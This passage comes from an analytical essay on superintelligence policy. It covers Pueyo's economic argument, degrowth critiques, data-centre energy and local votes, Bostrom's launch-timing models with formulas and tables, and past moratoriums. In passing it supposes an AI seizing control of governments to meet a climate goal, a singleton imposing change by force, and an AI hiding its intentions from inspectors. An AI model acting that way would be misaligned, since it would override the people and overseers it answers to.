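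Owners face the same pressure. Suppose two firms start equal and each earns 10% a year on its capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays 40% of its earnings to households and so grows at 6%. After a century, the first is about 41 times as large as the second. Pueyo expects the winners to be firms that belong to other firms or effectively to nobody, which would push dividends to households to zero. Owners might once have earned their income by choosing where to invest, but automated systems were already making half to two thirds of American share trades when he wrote. Senior managers would lose their jobs to AI too.

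A government whose main role was to serve markets would still collect whatever taxes it could negotiate with firms, and would go on providing surveillance and coercion. With little money reaching households, firms would sell mainly to other firms that were buying in order to grow, so the economy could keep expanding without benefiting anyone.

Bostrom argued that in such a huge economy even a tiny share of output would make people rich. Pueyo replies that this depends on the price of essentials. If output grows a thousandfold while people's share of it falls from 60% to 0.1%, their income still rises by two thirds. But if competition for land and energy also makes food ten times as expensive, they can buy only a sixth as much food as before.

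The argument about owners is the weakest part. In the example above, the firm that reinvests everything could belong to shareholders, who would get very rich by selling a few shares at a time. Owners lose only if firms escape their control. For that to happen, somebody would first have to set up ownerless firms, and governments would have to protect those firms' property from everyone who wanted a share of it.

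Pueyo concludes that superintelligence is a political and economic danger as well as a technical one. Even if some owners do well, most people would be at risk because they live on wages, and aligning each machine with its firm's goals does nothing to protect them. Seven years later, Kulveit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about gradual disempowerment.

### Whether greater use cancels efficiency

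Pueyo expects superintelligent firms to waste very little. With enough energy, they could recover minerals scattered through the environment or manufacture substitutes for scarce natural goods. But he thinks they would use every saving to grow. This is an extreme form of the rebound effect, in which a more efficient technology leads people to use more of it. If firms halve the resources they need for each product but make four times as many, they use twice as many resources in total. Even nuclear fusion would eventually reach a limit, because all energy use gives off heat. At 3% growth a year, energy use would be about 19 times its present level after a century and about 370 times after two.

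AI offers a small test of the rebound claim. According to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If a tenfold fall applied to all their work, they did about fifteen times as much of it. Some newer uses, such as making videos or running agents, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Greater use has therefore more than cancelled the efficiency gains in this industry, although new abilities and heavy investment would have increased use anyway.

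The claim is much weaker for the economy as a whole. The IEA estimates that extra growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4%, because most of the extra output would come from services in rich countries, and services need relatively little energy. Known uses of AI could save about 3% if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. The IEA expects energy policy to matter much more than AI-driven growth. A superintelligent economy might be very different, but in describing an extreme rebound, Pueyo also assumes that hardly any laws limit it.

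### Whether governments could regulate instead

The thought experiment's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of almost no regulation. If a government takes 30% of every firm's profits and gives the money to citizens, all firms grow more slowly but their ranking stays the same. Firms that would rather not pay gain no advantage over domestic competitors, because they all have to pay. The tax is harder to sustain if firms can move abroad.

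Pueyo expects reforms of this kind to meet serious obstacles. Globalisation has already moved power from governments to markets, and he thinks growing dependence on computers will make it harder to take back. Regulators can count nuclear materials, but they may not know how to define the software they want to forbid. He also compares people who live off such firms to parasites on a more capable host, except that parasites in nature survive by reproducing in great numbers, which people could not do. This last argument is only an analogy. Pensioners already live on other people's output because the law entitles them to. However, they also have votes, and the automated governments Pueyo describes might not need to care about those.

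Pueyo's remedy needs at least as much political power as the reforms he doubts. He wants democratic control of international markets and suggests a "common good balance sheet", devised by Christian Felber, which would score firms on their social and environmental record. Customers and governments could then favour firms that pay well and use few resources. A public strong enough to impose this could probably tax automated firms too. Pueyo answers that ordinary rules leave firms looking for ways around them, while his plan would change what makes a firm succeed. He also hopes the rich will support it because they would otherwise lose their place to machines. But an owner who expects to lose in the end may still hope to profit from moving first.

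O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take up the argument in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They say that almost nobody since Pueyo has connected AI with post-growth economics, a family of ideas, including degrowth, that reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy nations. In their view, an economy that fails to serve human wellbeing is unlikely to produce AI that does. They would limit the energy or computing that AI may use, convert the main laboratories into nonprofits, and, like Aguirre, favour tools over autonomous agents. They would also have AI aim for enough of several things, such as health, education and a stable climate, instead of as much as possible of one.

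Degrowth critics fear that a superintelligence trained on the idea of endless growth would treat people as resources for its own expansion. This argument needs more support, because a company can pursue growth without giving its AI the same goal. An AI that aims for enough rather than for growth is not automatically safe either. If told to keep the climate within limits forever, it might try to control every government to be certain of succeeding.

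O'Neill and colleagues are more persuasive about what holds back existing solutions. They note that renewable energy is cheaper than fossil fuels and that people know how to stop climate change, but that vested interests and economic structures get in the way. More intelligence would not obviously remove those obstacles. An advocate could reply that a singleton would remove them by force, but that is a reason to want a singleton rather than better energy research. O'Neill and colleagues do not ask people to give up AGI forever. They think it has enormous potential and that a post-growth economy would be more likely to share its benefits. Their dispute with the advocates is therefore partly about whether a post-growth economy should come before AGI.

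### Pandemics, asteroids and rival countries

A smaller economy would still face pandemics, asteroids and war, and would have less money and fewer researchers to deal with them. If Hanson is right, it would also innovate less. In some economic models, faster growth lowers the total risk of catastrophe.

Hickel replies that governments can pay for the innovation they need without expanding the rest of the economy. He would move engineers from advertising algorithms to renewable energy and public transport. By the same reasoning, some could work on vaccines or asteroid detection. If an economy shrank by 30% but doubled the share it spends on protection from 1% to 2%, spending on protection would still rise by 40%. Hickel also points out that profit-seeking firms neglect medicines for tropical diseases and that patents slowed the spread of Covid vaccines.

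This is a good answer for dangers that governments have already identified and know how to reduce. It is less convincing for unknown dangers, because useful discoveries often come from industries that nobody would have funded for safety. The chips that made modern AI possible, for example, came out of the video game market. Degrowth might reduce some background risk by easing climate change and other ecological damage, but it gives no particular protection against an engineered pathogen, which a small group could make even in a shrinking economy.

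Bostrom would also fear stagnation. Degrowth advocates can reply that research may continue after material use stops growing, and Pueyo accepts that GDP could keep rising through online services. But such a society would still have to stay safe, and decent living standards for ten billion people this century do not show that it could stay safe.

Restraint in one country also leaves the others free to continue. If the United States limited its data centres while China did not, the limit might only change who builds superintelligence first. Hickel's plan to produce fewer weapons would make governments more reluctant to fall behind. The degrowth answer is to act internationally. O'Neill and colleagues want countries to govern AI as a global commons and suggest a joint research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who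 studied how overlapping groups can manage a shared resource without a single ruler or a market.

Ostrom's best-known cases involve fisheries, pastures and irrigation, where neighbours can watch each other and usually survive one cheat. If one country secretly built a misaligned superintelligence, the others might have no chance to respond. A commons for AI would therefore need much stricter inspection than a fishery, and O'Neill and colleagues do not explain how it would stop a major power that refused to join. Degrowth shares this problem with every other proposal for a lasting halt.

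### The dispute over data centres

Most ecological campaigning about AI in 2025 and 2026 concerns electricity, water and ownership rather than superintelligence. Greenpeace asks who owns AI, who profits from it and who pays for the damage. *Artificial intelligence, data, computation*, by the French think tank The Shift Project, describes a cycle in which generative AI leads companies to build more computing capacity, which encourages more use. A joint statement on the website of EPIC, an American privacy organisation, demands that AI stay within planetary boundaries. The statement warned that data centres could use over 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2026, but they used 485 in 2025.

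The IEA now expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to a November projection reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The projection is based on governments' stated policies. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, adds that gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres in that year, and coal nearly half of the energy for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables will meet about 70% of demand. If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70%, emissions per unit of electricity fall by about 15%, so cleaner power offsets only part of the growth.

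That is a lot of electricity for one industry but a small share of the world's use. In April the IEA gave a slightly lower projection for data centres in 2030 of 950 terawatt-hours, around 3% of global electricity demand. Neither figure settles the long-term question, because a superintelligence that ran entirely on solar power could still ruin workers in the way Pueyo describes, and one that ran on coal for ten years might later help people repair the damage. For degrowth, the projection is mainly evidence that companies are expanding AI faster than they are saving energy.

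American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, 2026, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia reported in Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. They approved five full bans in California, Florida and Ohio, twelve partial bans, and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Other measures set zoning rules or required a public vote on projects that would use a lot of land, electricity or water. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes *Fortune*'s count of 45 measures, with the same single exception.

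The exception was Harwood, a town of about 940 people, where voters decided 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. Even this was not a clear vote for AI, since the mayor argued that the rules would also have burdened other businesses, and the rules would not have affected the large data centre that a developer was already planning there.

In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results of the other votes to anger over utility costs and pollution, so they were not a verdict on superintelligence either. A company that cannot build in one town can look for another, so local bans do not cap the total as O'Neill and colleagues want, and a six-month moratorium has little effect over the next million years. Pueyo hoped that concern about superintelligence would spread through movements formed over other harms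 of growth. These voters might be open to his argument, but most of them could get what they asked for if the data centres were quieter and cleaner and paid their own electricity bills.

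## Mathematical models of when to build superintelligence

Most proposals for delay don't specify how long it should last. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people go on dying in the meantime and other dangers remain. With numerical estimates of these effects, one can calculate the best date to build it. The most detailed attempt is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today.

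Bostrom compares AI development to surgery, whereas critics sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease has a small but growing chance of dying each day without an operation. The operation might kill the patient at once or bring many years of good health. It can make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for too long. In this comparison everyone alive is the patient, because ageing and disease will otherwise kill nearly all of us, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

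### Building now or never

Bostrom's simplest model offers two options, building superintelligence immediately or never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years if it succeeds. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 1 − 40 / 1,400, or about 97%.

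The 40 years are roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, 73, and the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that level, the average person would live another 1 / 0.0007 years, or a little over 1,400. Bostrom thinks this estimate is cautious, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

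It also assumes that the world stays safe for all those centuries. If a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction remained after superintelligence arrived, life expectancy would be about 580 years, but the break-even risk would still be 93%.

A cure for ageing matters much more. If superintelligence added only twenty years to the average life, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. In November, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gave the expected lifespan as 1,200 to 1,400 years, and reported that Bostrom stresses that the estimate is hypothetical and lacks clinical evidence.

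### Waiting for safety research

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets the launch come later and assumes that research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person's expected remaining years of life are

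*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)] / *m*₁.

The first part of the sum is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of being alive for the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. *E*(*t*) is highest at

*t*\* = (1 / *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The table gives the best wait in years, calculated from this formula.

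| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Both very fast and very slow research favour an early launch. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk. If research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, it has done nearly all it can within two years. If it removes only 1% each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived a launch today, so the wait loses 1.25 percentage points of survival and gains only 0.5. The best launch date is latest when research is slow but still fast enough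 to justify waiting. When the initial risk is very high, even 1% a year can justify a wait of decades, because a launch today would save almost nobody. With a 99% risk and no progress at all, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

These waits are short partly because Bostrom's rule permits launching at high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, the best time to launch by this rule is after about nine years, when launching would still have a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting another year would cut that chance by 1.6 percentage points, but under the rule, the deaths during that year would be a slightly greater loss.

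### How much the extra years are worth

The formula so far counts a year of life in the year 3000 as equal to one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom's middle case discounts it by 3% a year. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years today and the original 40 are worth 18, so the break-even risk for building now or never falls from 97% to 44%. The example from here on is a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, for which discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. The effect is far larger in less clear-cut cases. If research removes only 1% of the risk a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

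Better lives after the launch, by contrast, shorten the wait. If life afterwards were twice as good as life now, the wait in the example would fall from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it were ten times as good, to 4.1. But no improvement, however large, would bring it below 3.6 years. Once life afterwards is good enough, life before the launch hardly counts and all that matters is maximising the chance of getting the better life, which still requires some research. Discounting then shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because it makes people impatient for the better life. When life afterwards is ten times as good, a 3% discount rate cuts the wait from 9.1 years to 4.1.

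Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom takes this as evidence that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. He adopts a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power 0.74, so doubling a lifespan makes it only about 67% more valuable. If life is twice as good after the launch and the discount rate is 3%, this raises the wait in the example from 6.7 years to about 8.4. The choice of discount rate therefore affects the wait more than ordinary risk aversion does.

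All of these results treat the world as one average person. In the example, the basic formula gives a best wait of four months for somebody with ten years left to live and almost thirteen years for somebody with sixty years left. Bostrom adds that poor, sick or miserable people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best date moves earlier.

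That conclusion depends on counting the old as badly off. Someone might object that a person of eighty has already had a full life, and that the young should have the same chance before anyone puts that at risk. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best wait significantly longer, but he rejects it because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that very old people value their time, but not that they would want another thousand years. He also considers people's love for their grandchildren, which favours delay, and finds that their love for their parents roughly cancels this effect.

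### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Researchers have to guess what AGI will be like until it exists, and then they can study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it as an assistant. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress at that point, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and very slow progress after that.

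Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI arrives. For the first three months, safety research proceeds at a pace that would remove 90% of the risk in a year, which lowers it to about 11%. Over the next year, research halves the remaining risk to 5.6%. If research then removes only 5% of the remaining risk per year, waiting another year would lower the risk by less than 0.3 percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die during that year. The best pause in this example therefore lasts fifteen months and cuts the risk by almost three quarters.

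Bostrom finds that in many cases it would be best to reach AGI quickly and wait afterwards, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His reason is that a year of delay before AGI loses as many lives as a year of delay after it but improves safety less. In one of his scenarios, where AGI would normally arrive in five years, the best time to launch is after only 1.3 years.

Bostrom's advice to slow down after reaching AGI assumes that people will recognise AGI when they reach it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down now, so that work on the risks can keep up with capabilities. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Researchers can already study powerful systems and use them as assistants, so some of the rapid progress on safety that Bostrom expects after AGI may be available now. To that extent, Bostrom's model also supports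 slowing down before AGI.

Bostrom also considers how other changes during a delay could make waiting more or less harmful. If drugs soon cut age-related decline by 90%, a fifty-year wait would lose only as many lives as a wait of less than ten years does now. Waiting would be more harmful if AI just short of AGI spread biological weapons or set off a war. He thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better, since new medicines take years to test and distribute.

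Testing the system would also affect the date. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, and seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. Before any test, there is a 43% chance that the risk is at least 80%. Failing a test at the start would raise that chance to 78%, and passing would lower it to 7%. Such a test can identify a very dangerous system, but the average risk after a pass would still be about 20%. With these tests, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch instead of a fixed date, but the rule is useful only if whoever controls the system is prepared to follow it.

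Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters, or exempt the military and push AI work into secret programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause and make progress explosive once it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead at present is only a few months.

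### Whose deaths count

Bostrom's survey of earlier work mentions a simpler model, which Binder published in 2021 and which concerns the survival of humanity rather than of individuals. Suppose that other dangers have a yearly chance *h* of destroying humanity, and that a launch at time *t* fails with probability *p*(*t*). If the years before the launch have no value of their own, all that matters is the chance that humanity both reaches the launch and survives it:

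*S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*) × [1 − *p*(*t*)].

The rate at which this chance changes as people wait is

*S*′(*t*) = exp(−*ht*) × [−*p*′(*t*) − *h*(1 − *p*(*t*))].

Here *p*′(*t*) is the slope of the risk, which is negative while research is reducing it. Waiting raises the chance of success as long as the bracket is positive, so the best time to launch is when

−*p*′(*t*) / [1 − *p*(*t*)] = *h*.

The left side is the percentage rate at which the chance of a safe launch is growing. If that chance is growing by 2% a year, and other dangers have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, it is better to wait until the growth slows to 1% and then launch.

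Suppose the risk of launching starts at 20% and shrinks continuously at a rate of 10% a year, so that *p*(*t*) = 0.2 × exp(−0.1*t*). Under the rule, the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to *h* / (*h* + 0.1).

| Yearly background hazard | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | none |

A hazard *h* of 0.1% is the extinction risk that Stern assumed, and 2.5% is the death rate that Bostrom assigns to an average person. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast research is making it safer, yet one wants to wait thirty years and the other wants to launch today, because they disagree about whose deaths *h* should count. Delay does little harm if *h* counts only the end of humanity, but much more if it counts the death of each person now living.

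For someone who gives the two views equal weight, with each valuing a perfectly safe launch today at 1, the best wait is about six years, which isn't halfway between the two views' answers. The deaths of people now alive come so much faster than the expected end of humanity that they dominate the early part of the calculation.

The figure for those deaths is open to question. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population, not 2.5%. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading an average of 40 remaining years evenly over time, but most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three. With a rate of 0.75%, the wait in the last row of the table would be ten and a half years instead of none. In Bostrom's basic model, the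 wait of 9.4 years in the earlier example would rise to about twenty. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. But even someone who cares only about existing people has reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's basic formula suggests.

McAleese (2022) also examined this trade-off, focusing on how delay shifts risk from superintelligence to other causes. In the worked example, humanity faces a 20% risk if it launches today, all of it from superintelligence. Waiting thirty years at a background hazard of 0.1% cuts the total to 4%, with about 3% from other causes and 1% from superintelligence. At a hazard of 1%, even the best length of delay lowers the total only to 16%, nearly half of it from other causes.

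People who underestimate the hazard can wait too long. If they wait thirty years because they think the annual hazard is 0.1% when it is really 1%, their chance of success is 73%, compared with 80% if they had launched immediately. At McAleese's figure of 0.003% a year for existing state risks, the best wait would be about 65 years.

### Growth against extinction

Economists have studied a version of the problem in which the benefit of AI is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom describes it, Charles Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing and must decide how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

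A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so the planner should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that wellbeing equals a constant minus 1/consumption, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the cumulative risk is about 4%.

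In the second case, even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so no one-off risk above 14% could be worth taking for wealth alone. If AI also halved the death rate, and so doubled life expectancy, the acceptable risk would rise to 57%. Jones found more generally that a planner will tolerate much more risk once AI can reduce mortality, because extra wealth adds little to the wellbeing of people who are already rich, while extra years of life still add a lot. The acceptable risk in the economic models therefore depends largely on the question Bostrom raised, whether superintelligence would cure ageing.

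In Aschenbrenner's model, which Thorstad criticised for its assumptions about safety spending, faster growth can raise the risk of catastrophe in the short run and still improve humanity's chances, because people sooner become rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Suppose they reach that point when incomes have quadrupled, which takes 70 years at 2% growth and 35 years at 4%. If the yearly risk is 0.2% on the slower path and 0.3% on the faster one, the total risk over those years is 13% on the slower path and 10% on the faster one. But if faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.5%, the faster path would be worse, with a total risk of 16%.

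This argument also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. In the examples above, when people become ten times richer, the value of a year of life rises from six times a year's consumption to about eight if consumption keeps its value relatively well, or to 69 if it loses value quickly. People become much more willing to pay for safety only in the second case. Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later developed the model further. They treat the danger as a property of each level of technology, so a society that moves through a dangerous level faster spends less time exposed to it.

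That reasoning works for dangers that build up each year, such as the chance that somebody misuses an existing technology. It works much less well for superintelligence, because most of the risk comes from the transition itself, and making the transition faster doesn't reduce that risk. The growth models are therefore a better argument against degrowth than for building superintelligence early.

### Objections to Bostrom's conclusions

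Some readers took the 97% figure as a level of risk that Bostrom would accept. He has replied that it shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he built the later models because the simple one omits so much. He also says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Life expectancy is still an odd guide. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the 97% can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. On that reading, it would be acceptable by the model's standard to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom has answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a risky technology proceed, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when the chances were equal. But anyone who cares at all about humanity's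 future has a reason to think that gambling with everyone's life is worse than the lottery, because the lottery is certain to leave survivors.

Haggstrom's main objection is that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. He finds this startling from a philosopher whose earlier work did so much to make people care about them, and he sees the promise of a separate paper on the impersonal view as a way of avoiding responsibility for reckless conclusions. Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out because it may be one component of a better view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but Haggstrom objects to publishing this part first when politicians and AI companies may act on it, and Bostrom's slogans are easier to remember than the qualifications he attaches to them.

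Restricting the model to existing people doesn't make it reflect what those people want, either. Haggstrom points out that they have preferences about more than their own wellbeing, and he cares about future generations himself. He guesses, without survey evidence, that an average person offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would probably find the offer absurd. If he is right, a gamble can come out as worthwhile in the model even though most of the people it is meant to benefit would refuse it.

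The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient agrees to the operation. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and that the consent of a solid majority of the world's people would be a fair standard. He calls Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist. An advocate of launching could reply that nobody asks the dying to consent to a delay either. Either choice does impose something on people who object, but the impositions are not equal, because a delay leaves people facing the deaths they would have faced anyway, while a launch exposes healthy children to a new risk.

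The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only a tenth of people received it and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. Yet for the nine in ten who gained nothing, no risk would be worth taking. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and developers might gain more than others, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper. He also treats death as the worst outcome. If a failed launch instead led to lasting servitude or torture, and this was as bad as 1,400 years of healthy life would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

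Haggstrom was especially worried that the paper would encourage Amodei, whom he suspected of wanting to press ahead for glory. But Amodei called for a slower pace in his September essay. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei still hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it does, the case for hurrying to superintelligence gets weaker, because less of the benefit would depend on superintelligence.

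The LessWrong post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* also makes Yudkowsky's reply that a failed launch would kill the same patients, and adds the loss of everyone who might have come after them. Bostrom's formula already counts the patients' deaths, and if only existing people count, even a very high risk does not justify the delay that Yudkowsky and Soares want. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, then under the formula, the best time to launch is after 22 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%. To reject that launch, Yudkowsky and Soares have to give weight to the people who would never be born.

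## What past bans and moratoriums show about slowing AI

The timing models assume that people can stop and restart AI development whenever they choose. But a halt might collapse within a year, or it might last so long that humanity never builds superintelligence. In September 2023 Matthew Barnett looked for evidence in earlier moratoriums, as part of an Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's proposal for a halt.) He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He opposed such a halt but was unsure about a brief one.

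### How earlier moratoriums ended

Barnett divided moratoriums into those that are soon lifted and those that turn into indefinite bans. The table lists his examples and what happened to them later.

| Subject | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Scientists agreed on safety rules in February 1975 and resumed most of the work |
| Consumer genetic tests in the United States | 2013 | The regulator began approving tests in 2015 |
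| American funding of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous | 2014 | The government resumed funding in December 2017, then ordered a new pause in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| Human cloning | 1990s onwards | Dozens of national bans remain in force |
| Editing genes that children inherit | Varies by country | Many bans remain in force, despite a breach in China in 2018 |
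| German nuclear power | 2011 | A three-month moratorium led to a phase-out, and the last reactors closed in April 2023 |

The history is more complicated than Barnett's division suggests. He treats the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty as the 1958 moratorium written into law, but the Soviet Union had already broken the moratorium in September 1961, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The treaty lasted partly because it was less restrictive and let its members keep testing underground. France and China never signed it and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

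Germany is also a weaker example than it looks of a moratorium leading to a ban by accident. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, suspended the extension with a three-month moratorium after the Fukushima accident, and then returned to a phase-out. The moratorium therefore revived an old plan that had wide support. Germany's case is still a warning about AI, because a movement to ban superintelligence already exists and would try to extend any pause.

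Four of the seven moratoriums led to lasting bans. Barnett picked well-known cases to illustrate two outcomes, and a moratorium that failed within weeks is unlikely to be well known, so his sample shows that both outcomes happen but not how often. Even if he had drawn the seven at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of moratoriums that lead to lasting bans would run from about 25% to 84%.

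How much people have to give up may be a better guide to whether a ban lasts than a count of past bans. Few people wanted cloned babies, nuclear powers could still test underground after they banned atmospheric tests, and Germany could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity. The moratoriums on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research stopped work that many scientists thought valuable, and both ended. AI is valuable to far more people than either kind of research, so if this pattern holds, a halt to AI would be short.

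The recombinant DNA moratorium ended partly because scientists had agreed on what would make the work safe, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Barnett doubted that AI researchers could reach a similar agreement. The main worry is that an AI system will hide its intentions even under close inspection. If regulators demand proof of safety, developers may therefore be unable to provide it for decades. Restarting would also look more dangerous each year as unused hardware improvements built up, so Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary halt by default.

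### What enforcement would take

Barnett's main argument against an indefinite halt rests on the falling cost of training AI. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over thirty years. Barnett inferred that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with that much computing, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Nobody knew how to do this then, and GPT-4, which by outside estimates used about twenty times as much computing, fell well short of human level. But the brain shows that it is physically possible, and a halt would have to last for as long as anyone might find the method.

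The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. In image recognition, better methods have also halved the amount of computing needed about every nine months, the same rate that Aguirre cites. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000 in ten years. If a ban stopped all research on methods but the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the same run would cost $62 million after ten years, $4 million after twenty and $240,000 after thirty. After the 45 years that human enhancement might need, it would cost less than $4,000.

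To prevent this, governments would have to control both hardware and research on methods, which people can do with small experiments and share as text. Barnett compared the problem to tax havens, which survive because each haven profits, even though governments broadly agree that they want to get rid of them. A country that broke an AI ban might profit far more, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a halt of more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. He illustrated this with the "freedom tag" from Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, a compulsory necklace with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to officers in monitoring stations. He also feared that the distrust created by such a system would outlast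 it, as East German political attitudes have outlasted the East German state.

This argument depends on hardware improving at its old pace during the halt. AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a halt would remove much of the funding for better ones. If the price of computing halved only every five years, the costs above would take twice as long to fall. That would matter a lot for a thirty-year halt but little for a permanent one, which would still eventually require policing ordinary computers.

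### The replies from the same debate

David Manheim, who favoured strict regulation, answered that most treaties do some good without achieving everything, and that none has yet led to global tyranny. One of his examples was the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which established the ban, and the ozone layer is recovering. The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for about five years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted, and this did not require spying on citizens.

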